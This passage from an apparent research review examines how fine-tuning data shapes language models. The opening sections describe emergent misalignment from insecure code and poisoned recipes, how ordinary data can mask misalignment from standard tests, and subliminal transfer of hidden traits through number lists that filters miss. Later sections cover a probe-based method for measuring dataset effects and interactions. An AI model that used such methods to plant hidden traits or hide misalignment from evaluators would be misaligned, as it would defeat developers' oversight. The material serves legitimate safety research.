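Developers rarely train a model only on bad examples, and mixing in ordinary data weakens the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. One gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, and the other five hardly ever did. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers on the same subject, and saw misalignment only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. These results suggest that a few bad examples in a large, varied dataset may do little harm.

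Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when the questions also told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which made them look more like the training data, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

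Later training on good data helps more. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the Python instruction. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

### Disagreement about the cause and size of the effect

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters, or personas, that a model learns from its pretraining text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on it strengthens that character and its other behaviour. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that grew stronger after fine-tuning. One was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned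 models' activations made them behave better.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that the fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. In his tests, a model trained on insecure code assigned harmful sentences about the same probability as the base model did. But loss of safety training can hardly explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

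Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and argue that the effect depends on the particular training data. They changed the format of several datasets while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later draw harmful answers.

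Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it brittle. They made a model misaligned with bad financial advice, and about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure it and protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again, so they had mistaken an effect of length for an effect of content.

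*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering eight models and 13 datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts and good answers. Models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways, for example by deceiving users or by discriminating. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

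The sceptics have good reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is one general phenomenon with a stable size. But their results also make it harder to judge a dataset by reading it. If changing the format can halve the effect, and the length of the answers can reverse a conclusion, a description of the content leaves out much of what determines the side effects.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

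Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is even harder to detect by reading. It happens during distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's output. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved pandas, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a correctly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They also trained a control student on lists from a teacher that had received no such instruction.

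The panda teacher's student named the panda as its favourite animal more often than the control did. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Cloud and colleagues had found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in a similar way, and that code and written-out reasoning, like numbers, can carry traits.

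A content filter would have caught the word "panda" or numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but it would have missed the preference itself, because only ordinary numbers were left. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the panda teacher's lists from the control's, and it did barely better than guessing. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a more elaborate method, an automatic search, to recover roughly what the teacher had been told. But the search also worked on datasets that hardly changed the student, so finding a trait in the data does not show that a model will learn it.

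### When the student is a different model

Cloud and colleagues found that the student had to start from the same base model as the teacher. Their mathematical explanation is that when the student and teacher start with the same parameters, a small training step on the teacher's output tends to move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports this finding. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, but did not improve a student from a different base model.

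In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to the condition. They used small models, most with 160 million parameters, and counted a transfer when a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| How teacher and student differ | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
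| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

A trait can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. In one of the exceptions, a student with different starting parameters and data order gained 61 points.

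It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the number of added parameters was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained a whole model, so LoRA is not essential, though their model was far smaller. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Gemma than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral. Qwen also became less likely to name some animals after training on the numbers associated with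 those animals.

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and they should record which model wrote it, because a filter cannot recover that information later. In some forms of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher-written text for a filter to check. Tang and colleagues found that students picked up the teacher's preferences more consistently this way than through lists of numbers.

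### Choosing what to measure

A developer who tested the insecure-code model only on programming would have found only worse code. Developers therefore have to test for effects outside the dataset's purpose, as Sahak and colleagues did when they looked for spill-over between linguistic abilities. A standard safety test may not be enough either. Rao and colleagues tried one that used harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because their models gave harmful answers mainly to innocent questions. The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured, which include deception, sycophancy and hallucination, are a reasonable start. Some test questions should also resemble the training data in format and subject, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with such questions that the usual ones had missed.

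Probes have the same limitation, because they find only what someone thought to look for. Belinkov points out that this restricts researchers to properties they already think are relevant, and often to existing labelled datasets, many of them only in English. A developer could add a probe for hostility towards people after reading about emergent misalignment, but nobody checking lists of random numbers would think to probe for a love of pandas.

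Wang and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a property in advance. They ranked the about 2.1 million features in their sparse autoencoder by how much their activity on the training data rose after fine-tuning. The top 100 included the feature linked to dubious characters and three linked to sarcasm. Someone would still have to interpret those 100 features and decide which mattered. Wang and colleagues also already knew that their models were misaligned, and they left open whether the method could find a problem that nobody expected.

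## Measuring a dataset's effect with a set of probes

A developer who doesn't know which side effects to expect can run the same broad set of tests on every model, whatever its training data were meant to teach. In 2023, Sahak and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, with probes as the tests. This seems to have been the first systematic attempt to measure the effects of whole datasets this way, including how datasets change one another's effects. Their models are now old and their probes do not test safety, but the results are relevant to a developer who hopes to measure a dataset's effect once and then rely on it in other mixtures, because most of the datasets they tested did not have a fixed effect.

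### From scores to effects

The procedure starts with a fixed set of $K$ probing tests. Running all of them on a model gives a list of $K$ scores, called the model's state vector $S$. If the tests measure tense and word order, a model that scores 88% and 80% has the state vector (88, 80).

Finding the individual effect of a dataset $X$ takes two models. One is the reference state, trained on some data $I$, which may be nothing beyond the original pretraining. The other has trained on $I$ and $X$ combined, written $[X, I]$. The effect is the difference between their state vectors:

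$$E(X) = S([X, I]) - S(I)$$

If adding $X$ moves the scores from (88, 80) to (85, 86), its effect is (−3, +6). A single quality score for the dataset would not show that it hurt performance on one test and improved it on the other.

Suppose a second dataset $Y$ has the effect (+1, +2). If effects simply added up, training on both datasets would change the scores by (−2, +8). The interaction effect is the gap between that prediction and the measured result:

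$$Int(X, Y) = E([X, Y]) - E(X) - E(Y)$$

If the scores actually change by (−2, +5), the interaction effect is (0, −3). Together, the two datasets raise the word-order score by 3 less than the sum of their separate effects.

Writing out each effect as a difference between state vectors gives

$$Int(X, Y) = S([X, Y, I]) - S([X, I]) - S([Y, I]) + S(I)$$

so the researcher needs four models: one trained on the reference data alone, one with $X$ added, one with $Y$ added and one with both. The formula also has a more practical reading. $S([X, Y, I]) - S([Y, I])$ is the effect of $X$ on a model that already has $Y$, and $S([X, I]) - S(I)$ is its effect on a model that doesn't. The interaction effect is the difference between them, or how much the presence of $Y$ changes what $X$ does.

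Sahak and colleagues use two imaginary sets of film or product reviews, labelled positive or negative, to illustrate how an interaction could arise. In the first set, all the positive reviews share a sentence structure that no negative review has. In the second, all the positive reviews are in the present tense and all the negative ones are in the past. A model trained on either set could get the labels right by combining the accidental clue with words such as "good". Neither clue works across both sets, so a model trained on both may come to rely on the words alone. It would then be better at spotting emotional words, and worse at parsing and recognising tense, than we would expect from the two sets' separate effects.

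### Testing whether an interaction is real

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different scores, so a measured interaction may be due to chance. To test for this, Sahak and colleagues rewrite the definition as a linear regression, with one equation for each probing test:

$$S^{(k)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 i_X + \beta_2 i_Y + \beta_3 i_X i_Y + \epsilon$$

Here $S^{(k)}$ is a model's score on test $k$. The variable $i_X$ is 1 if the training data include $X$ and 0 if they don't, and $i_Y$ does the same for $Y$. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the variation that the datasets don't explain. With neither dataset, the predicted score is $\beta_0$. Adding only $X$ changes it by $\beta_1$, and adding only $Y$ changes it by $\beta_2$. The product $i_X i_Y$ is 1 only when both are present, so $\beta_3$ is the interaction effect, the part of their combined effect beyond the sum of their separate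 effects.

This form of the definition lets researchers use analysis of variance, a standard method that compares $\beta_3$ with the variation between repeated runs. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an interaction at least this large if the true interaction were zero. Sahak and colleagues call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For individual effects, they use a t-test, which compares five runs with the dataset to five without it.

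### What the definitions assume

Sahak and colleagues assume that the probes are perfectly valid and reliable. They also require all the tests to use the same kind of score, though it doesn't have to be accuracy.

They also assume that the data and the training objective determine a single best set of parameters, and that training always reaches it. They can therefore write $S([X, I])$ without mentioning the seed, the order of the examples or the length of training. In practice, each run stops at a different one of many reasonably good solutions, so they averaged their experimental results over several runs.

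Under this assumption, repeating a dataset can't have any effect, because the best solution for the data stays the same however often training samples it. Yet developers often repeat their best documents on purpose. They can still compare a real model trained with the repeats to one trained without them, but the theory doesn't explain why the scores would differ.

Finally, $X$, $Y$ and $I$ must not share examples. If $Y$ were a copy of $X$, combining the two would add nothing, and the formula would give an interaction of $-E(X)$, so a dataset would appear to interact strongly with itself. Sahak and colleagues avoid this by redefining each dataset to exclude anything it shares with the others. To do the same with web text, a developer would first need to find the duplicates.

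### The experiment

Sahak and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on six datasets from GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. The datasets were of three types, with two of each.

| Dataset | What the model learns to judge | Type |
|---|---|---|
| COLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Single sentence |
| SST2 | Whether a sentence is positive or negative in sentiment | Single sentence |
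| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | Paraphrase |
| STSB | How similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Paraphrase |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Inference |
| RTE | Whether a conclusion follows from a text | Inference |

They cut each dataset to 2,490 examples, so that differences in size would not affect the comparison, and trained for three passes over the data. The model had one shared body and a separate output layer for each task, and a tag on each example directed it to the right layer. To train on several datasets at once, they shuffled all the examples together, so a mixture of two datasets was twice as large as one alone. The results therefore show the effect of adding data and training for longer, rather than swapping one dataset for another.

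After fine-tuning, the researchers froze the shared body and trained linear probes on it for nine tests from SentEval, the collection that includes the tense task.

| Test | What the probe has to decide |
|---|---|
| Length | Which of six length ranges the sentence falls into |
| Depth | How many levels its grammatical tree has |
| TopConst | Which main parts it has, such as a noun phrase and then a verb phrase |
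| BigramShift | Whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present |
| SubjNumber | Whether the subject is singular or plural |
| ObjNumber | Whether the direct object is singular or plural |
| OddManOut | Whether one noun or verb is a substitute for the original |
| CoordInv | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order |

They left out SentEval's tenth test, in which the probe has to pick one of 1,000 words, because the probe would have scored poorly with so many possible answers.

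### How many runs it took

Six datasets allow 64 mixtures, including the empty one. If the model learned the datasets one after another and the order mattered, there would be 1,957 sequences. With five seeds each, that is 9,785 runs per model, which is probably the "around 10k" in the paper. Shuffling the examples together meant that order no longer mattered, but 64 mixtures, two models and five seeds still required 640 runs.

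To reduce the number further, Sahak and colleagues trained only on mixtures that either stayed within one type of dataset or drew equally on several types. They also left out mixtures of four or six datasets, which they needed only for more complicated interactions. This left 30 mixtures, including one with no fine-tuning. They report 300 runs per model in the main text, but in the appendix they multiply 30 mixtures by two models and five seeds, so 300 is the total for both models, or 150 per model.

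The number of mixtures grows quickly with more datasets, even if the developer only wants to measure each individual effect and each interaction between two datasets from a single reference state. Six datasets would take 22 mixtures, and 20 would take 211. With five seeds per mixture, 20 datasets would require 1,055 runs. One supervised fine-tuning run for the larger Olmo 3 model costs an estimated $18,000 or so, which would bring the total to roughly $19 million. A developer of a large model could afford to test a few chosen mixtures this way, but not every pair.

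### A worked example with word order

The results for RoBERTa on BigramShift, the word-order test, show how the formulas work. Each effect is in percentage points of accuracy. The test has 1,000 sentences, so one point equals ten sentences.

Fine-tuning on COLA alone raised the score by 5.78 points, which makes sense because COLA trains a model to detect ungrammatical sentences, and swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. Fine-tuning on SST2 alone lowered the score by 8.76 points. A model can often classify sentiment from individual words, so this training may do little to make it track word order.

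If the effects of the two datasets added up, fine-tuning on both would lower the score by 2.98 points. Instead, the score rose to 4.32 points above the original model's. The model trained on SST2 alone scored 8.76 points below the original, and adding COLA to its training data raised the score by 13.08 points.

| Fine-tuning data | Word-order score compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| COLA | +5.78 |
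| SST2 | −8.76 |
| Both, if the effects added up | −2.98 |
| Both, as measured | +4.32 |

The interaction effect, $\beta_3$ in the regression, is 4.32 − (−2.98) = +7.30 points (p < 0.001). $\beta_1$ is 5.78 and $\beta_2$ is −8.76.

Adding COLA first and SST2 second gives the same total, but COLA then raises the score by 5.78 points instead of 13.08, and SST2 lowers it by 1.46 instead of 8.76. Neither figure for a dataset is more correct, because each measures the effect of adding it to a model with different prior training.

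A developer who tested each dataset separately might reject SST2 because it greatly lowers the word-order score, but SST2 would lower that score only slightly in a mixture that contained COLA. The developer would also underestimate COLA. Removing it from the mixture would lower the score by 13.08 points, more than twice its effect when tested alone.

### Different models, different effects

Sahak and colleagues summarised each dataset by averaging its individual effect over ten reference states: no fine-tuning, each of the other five datasets, and four mixtures of two others. Six datasets and nine tests give 54 such averages for each model. Of these 54 combinations of dataset and test, 33 had a significant average effect on at least one model, but only 13 had one on both.

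Of the 54 combinations, 22 had significant effects on BERT and 24 on RoBERTa. The models shared 13 of these, but about ten would have coincided if each model's effects had fallen at random, so a clear effect on one model was a poor guide to whether the other would show one. The 13 shared effects do all have the same sign on both models, which would be very unlikely by chance. BERT and RoBERTa also have nearly the same design, whereas a developer who forecasts a large model's behaviour from a small proxy run has to extrapolate much further.

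Datasets with the same purpose did not have the same effects either. MRPC and STSB both train a model to recognise paraphrases, but their sentences come from different sources, and MRPC uses yes-or-no labels while STSB uses scores. Of the seven tests that showed a significant effect of at least one of these datasets on BERT, only two showed an effect of both. On RoBERTa, only one of five did. Knowing the effects of one paraphrase dataset is therefore little help in predicting those of another.

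The two inference datasets, QNLI and RTE, seemed to change the models least, with at most two significant effects each on either model. Sahak and colleagues suggest that this is because the probes test properties of single sentences, while inference depends on how sentences relate to each other. If so, the two datasets may have changed the models in ways that none of the nine tests could detect.

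### The effect depends on the data already used

The averages hide large differences between reference states. The table gives the effect of adding COLA to RoBERTa's training data in all ten cases, on three of the tests.

| Data already used | BigramShift | TopConst | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.78 | +8.62 | +2.18 |
| SST2 | +13.08 | +6.18 | −0.66 |
| MRPC | +7.94 | −1.58 | −5.48 |
| STSB | +11.90 | +3.80 | −3.84 |
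| QNLI | +5.86 | +0.38 | −3.68 |
| RTE | +7.78 | +6.04 | −1.82 |
| MRPC and QNLI | +8.80 | +0.24 | −5.58 |
| MRPC and RTE | +8.64 | +3.10 | +0.56 |
| STSB and QNLI | +11.02 | +0.88 | −4.04 |
| STSB and RTE | +10.86 | −5.98 | −5.12 |

COLA's improvement to the word-order score was statistically significant in every case, but its size varied by a factor of more than two. COLA raised the length score by 2.18 points when RoBERTa had no other fine-tuning data, but lowered it by 5.12 points when the data already included STSB and RTE (p < 0.001 for both). The average effect on the length score over all ten cases was −2.75 points, so a developer who relied on it would have wrongly expected COLA to lower the score when used alone.

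Sahak and colleagues therefore looked for effects that persist as the other data change. They counted an effect as persistent if it was significant in at least 70% of the reference states, a threshold they chose "for argument's sake". They say that 60% or 80% would have made no major difference, because most effects appear in fewer than half of the cases. Only five combinations of dataset and test passed:

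| Dataset | Test | Direction | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLA | BigramShift | Up | Both |
| COLA | OddManOut | Up | RoBERTa |
| SST2 | Length | Down | Both |
| SST2 | BigramShift | Down | Both |
| SST2 | TopConst | Down | RoBERTa |

The other four datasets had no persistent effects. A persistent effect is reliable only in direction, not in size. For example, SST2 lowered RoBERTa's word-order score in all ten cases, but the drop ranged from 1.46 to 8.76 points.

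Searching for persistent effects this way is probably the most useful part of the method for someone who doesn't yet know the final mixture. An effect that appears with many kinds of other data is more likely to appear with a new kind. But the ten reference states all came from the same six small datasets, so they cover much less variety than a developer's real choices.

### Effects on abilities the dataset was not meant to train

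A spill-over effect is a change in an ability that the dataset was not meant to train. SST2 is the clearest example, because it labels only sentiment but affected almost everything the probes tested. On RoBERTa, its average effect was negative and significant on all nine tests, from −1.57 points for tense to −7.12 for length. On BERT, it significantly lowered scores on six of the nine. The losses included the two tests of syntax, or sentence structure, that Sahak and colleagues single out. The word-order score fell by 1.99 points on BERT and 4.43 on RoBERTa, and the TopConst score by 3.92 and 5.88.

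Sahak and colleagues find this odd, since learning about sentiment should have nothing to do with losing track of sentence structure. They suspect that factors such as the choice of model, the training settings and interactions between datasets create false correlations, and they call for more work to identify these factors. A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning changes the activations to suit the new task, which can make information the task doesn't need harder for a linear probe to read. Mosbach and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning can make information less accessible to a probe as well as more accessible. Neither explanation implies that users would notice any change in the model's grammar.

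Sahak and colleagues' other example of spill-over runs in the opposite direction. COLA, a dataset about grammar, raised scores on OddManOut and CoordInv, which they class as tests of meaning. The altered sentences in these tests are still grammatical but make less sense. However, the only tests on which COLA significantly improved both models were BigramShift, OddManOut and CoordInv, which are also the only three tests of whether something is wrong with the sentence. COLA trains a model to make a very similar judgment. On that view, the improvement is close to what the dataset was meant to do, and it looks like a side effect only because the tests are divided into grammar and meaning.

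Calling something spill-over therefore requires a decision about what the dataset was for. In safety, too, if a dataset of polite refusals makes a model refuse harmless medical questions, one developer might call that a side effect and another might say the model learned refusal too well. The size and direction of the change matter more than its name when choosing data, so there is good reason to run every test on every dataset, not only the tests that seem relevant.

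### How the datasets interact

Each model has 15 possible pairs of datasets, so the two models have 30 pairs and, across the nine tests, 270 interaction effects. About a quarter of these effects, 71, are significant, although with so many comparisons some will be false alarms.

Sahak and colleagues describe the interactions as concentrated, reporting that a pair interacted significantly on no more than three of the nine tests in 28 of the 30 cases. The significance marks in their published tables show 24 such cases. The text mentions only SST2 with RTE as an exception, on both models. The tables also show four significant interactions each for four other cases: COLA with STSB and SST2 with MRPC on RoBERTa, and MRPC with STSB and MRPC with RTE on BERT. Most pairs still interact on only a few tests.

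The interactions also agree poorly between the models. Only seven are significant on both, and chance alone would produce about nine. Three of those seven have opposite signs. For example, when SST2 and RTE were used together, the score for recognising a plural object was 5.48 points higher than the separate effects predict on RoBERTa and 2.00 points lower on BERT. Individual effects, by contrast, had a consistent direction when they appeared on both models. These results give no reason to expect an interaction measured on one model to hold on another.

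Two datasets can interact even when neither has a clear effect on its own. On BERT, neither COLA nor RTE had a significant average effect on Depth, the test of a sentence's grammatical tree, but their interaction was −2.62 points. All the significant interactions on that test for BERT are of this kind. A developer who tried to save runs by testing only pairs of datasets with clear individual effects would miss them.

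Sahak and colleagues suggest that similar datasets interact less, but the evidence is limited. They base this on the only two pairs without a significant interaction, MRPC with QNLI and QNLI with RTE, both on RoBERTa. They describe both pairs as similar, although their grouping puts MRPC and QNLI in different types. The two paraphrase datasets, which they elsewhere call very similar, interacted on three tests on RoBERTa and four on BERT. COLA and SST2, both single-sentence datasets, produced the large word-order interaction in the worked example.

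### Mixtures of three datasets

Real training sets combine many datasets, so it would help if developers could predict a large mixture's effect from the interactions between pairs. Sahak and colleagues leave interactions among three or more datasets to future work. But their tables allow a rough check, because they give the effects of COLA and SST2 on models already trained on two other datasets.

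If only pairs interact, the effect of SST2 on a model trained on MRPC and QNLI should be its effect alone, plus its interaction with MRPC, plus its interaction with QNLI. For word order on RoBERTa, the predicted effect is −8.76 + 5.64 + 2.12 = −1.00 points, but the measured effect was −4.60. The other mixtures turned out worse.

| Data already used | Effect of SST2 predicted from pairs | Measured effect |
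|---|---|---|
| MRPC and QNLI | −1.00 | −4.60 |
| MRPC and RTE | +2.66 | −4.60 |
| STSB and QNLI | 0.00 | −5.92 |
| STSB and RTE | +3.66 | −4.14 |

In two of the four cases, the pairs predict that SST2 will improve the score, but it clearly made the score worse. Ignoring the interactions and predicting −8.76 every time would have been more accurate on average.

This pattern may arise because adding any one of the other datasets reduces the damage that fine-tuning on SST2 alone does to word order. With two other datasets, the sum of the pairs counts this protection twice, but the model may benefit from it only once. Chance could also contribute, because every interaction with SST2 uses the same measurement of the model trained on SST2 alone. If that score happened to be too low, all these interactions would look too large.

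The same calculation works much better for COLA's effect on word order. It predicts 8.02, 9.94, 11.98 and 13.90 points for the four mixtures, and the measured effects were 8.80, 8.64, 11.02 and 10.86. It fails again for COLA's effect on the length test. With MRPC and RTE, it predicts −9.48 points, but the measured effect was +0.56. The pairs are sometimes enough to predict a mixture of three datasets, but a developer can't tell when without training on the mixture.

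### What this means for choosing data

An effect in these experiments depends on the dataset, the model and the mixture of fine-tuning data, and changing any of them can change its size or even its direction. For example, COLA improves word order by 5.78 points in RoBERTa with no other fine-tuning data, and the figure is incomplete without those conditions.

A developer deciding whether to add a dataset therefore learns most from comparing the planned mixture with and without it, on the model they plan to train. This takes two sets of runs rather than hundreds, and it includes all the interactions, even those among many datasets. It does not explain where the effect comes from, but the decision may not require that. The result may no longer hold if the developer later makes a large change to the mixture or switches to another base model.

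Removing a dataset from a mixture likewise undoes its effect in that mixture, not the effect it had when tested alone. If a developer might drop two datasets, testing each removal separately is not enough, because each may look harmless while the remaining dataset makes up for the loss. This could happen with two datasets that both teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Sahak and colleagues suggest recording a dataset's known effects in its documentation. Given their results, such a record would need to name the model and the other training data to be very useful.

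These results all come from sentence classifiers fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to modern models, but a dataset's effect probably still depends on the other data, since safety experiments on much larger models have found this too. For instance, when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave far fewer misaligned answers to the usual questions.

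### Later work on the same problem

No study seems to have built directly on the state-vector framework, either by repeating it on a modern model or by replacing its grammar tests with safety probes. Other researchers have studied the same problem with different methods.

The closest parallel is *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025). Krishna, Naik and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on one dataset at a time, then tested each resulting model on mathematics, code, inference, sentiment and toxicity. Each model's scores form a row much like a state vector, except that they come from the model's answers and not from probes. Subtracting the original model's row gives the individual effects.

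Several effects did not match what the subject of the data would suggest. Fine-tuning on code raised the score on school mathematics problems by 9.40 points, while fine-tuning on Goat, a dataset of arithmetic, raised it by only 3.64. Training on mathematics did not help with code. Krishna and colleagues think the length of the answers matters, because the code dataset has long answers like those in the mathematics problems and Goat has short ones. Datasets on the same subject also had different effects. Fine-tuning on IMDB film reviews raised accuracy at judging the sentiment of Flipkart product reviews from 63.55% to 85.55%, but fine-tuning on Amazon product reviews lowered it to 39.95%.

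The balance of labels also affected accuracy. When Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50%, the model's accuracy on IMDB reviews was 57.80%, compared with 77.15% for the original balance. They suggest that the model had learned to treat long reviews as negative, because negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer. Both versions of the data fit the description "product reviews labelled by sentiment", so a developer relying on that description would not have expected such different results.

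The researchers analyzed the whole table of scores with principal component analysis, which finds groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together. Four components accounted for about 75% of the variation, and the researchers named them reasoning, sentiment, general language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. This could help a developer summarize dozens of tests. However, the names are interpretations, and one of the sentiment tests ended up in the reasoning group. The table also has only ten models, so adding more could easily change the groups.

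Behavioural scores are closer than probe scores to what users experience, but they can be just as hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on an inference dataset, the model's accuracy on Flipkart reviews fell from 63.55% to 5.85%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model may have been giving answers in the wrong form rather than failing to recognise an angry review. Krishna and colleagues did not test mixtures, so their results show spill-over in a more recent model but provide no evidence about interactions.

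In their discussion of interactions, Sahak and colleagues asked whether anyone could predict the affected abilities from the datasets alone, which would avoid most of the training runs. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, an essay on how post-training shapes a model's values, researchers have done some work on predicting how well a model will learn a dataset but less on predicting how it will then behave. One method can predict unintended behaviour from the data, but only if the researcher already knows what kind to look for, such as a preference for a particular animal. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a method that starts instead with a change in behaviour. It represents the change and the training examples as vectors of activations and looks for examples that point in the same direction as the change. The researchers then edit the dataset and retrain the model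 to check that those examples were responsible.

A developer can also ask a language model to predict a dataset's effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for an auditing model to read a dataset, imagine another model fine-tuned on it, and list the changes in behaviour it expects, from most to least likely, including changes on subjects that the data never mention. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and based on a feature of the dataset that the auditor can identify. A developer could use this list to decide which probes and behavioural tests to run, instead of relying on a fixed set like SentEval. But requiring an identifiable feature would rule out some of the effects that are hardest to foresee, because, as *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* points out, a dataset can pass on signals that nobody can observe in its individual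 examples.

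## Whether the measurement can be repeated

Anything that makes a probe's score vary from run to run can be mistaken for an effect of the dataset. To guard against this, Sahak and colleagues trained on each mixture with five seeds. Some of the effects they report as significant are as small as 0.3 percentage points. An effect that small might not appear again with new seeds, other test sentences or a different computer, and more training runs reduce only part of this uncertainty.

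### The training seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs on the same collection of text, with ten random seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probes for seven linguistic properties gave similar results across seeds. But two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss and unusual accuracy on standard tests. A developer who compared one of these with a normal run might have wrongly attributed the difference to the training data.

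Average scores also hid a lot of disagreement between runs. For models that differed only in their seed, agreement on individual multiple-choice questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some measures of activations are unstable even on average. *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (2021) describes tests for social bias that compare the directions of activation vectors. Some of these tests led to opposite conclusions about models that differed only in their seed.

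*Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019) gives a rough estimate of this noise for probes. Across five random initialisations of a sentence encoder, the standard deviation averaged about one percentage point. If that figure held for a developer's models, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a two-point gap could easily arise by chance. With five runs on each side, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point effect. The same chance of detecting a one-point effect would require 17 runs on each side.

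The noise can be much larger. Sahak and colleagues' tables do not give standard deviations, but we can estimate limits on them from the significance marks. Adding COLA, the grammar dataset, to a mixture that already contained STSB and RTE lowered one of RoBERTa's scores by 5.98 points, but the drop was not significant. With five runs for each mixture, the scores must have had a standard deviation of at least four points between runs. In another comparison, a change of 2.18 points was significant at the 0.001 level, so the standard deviation was at most 0.7. A developer therefore has to measure the noise for each test and mixture before deciding how many runs are enough.

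Five fine-tuning seeds also don't capture the randomness of pretraining, because every run started from the same published copy of BERT or RoBERTa. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times so that researchers could test conclusions about the procedure that produces a model, rather than about one trained model. Developers need such tests only if they plan to pretrain a new model instead of fine-tuning a particular existing one.

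### The probe's seed

Training a probe can also involve chance, which can change a conclusion. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes with three seeds each. Its models include base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, so the difference between their scores estimates how post-training changed probe accuracy.

| Probe seed | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Difference |
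|---|---|---|---|
| 1729 | 93.8% | 83.3% | −10.5 points |
| 2718 | 93.8% | 81.2% | −12.6 points |
| 3141 | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0 |

Post-training appears to do serious damage with two of the seeds but has no effect with the third. All the published scores are multiples of 1/48, so the test set probably had only 48 items, which would mean that a drop of 10.5 points is about five items.

Probes take little compute to train, so a researcher can train each one with many seeds and average the scores. Some probes don't need repeated training. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses a mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average activation vector of one class of sentences from that of the other and classifies new sentences along the resulting direction. This probe has no starting weights, so its result depends only on the sentences used to fit it.

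Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible without making it reliable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) retrained 864 probes with the same seed and got identical scores, but notes that this doesn't show how much the scores would change with another seed.

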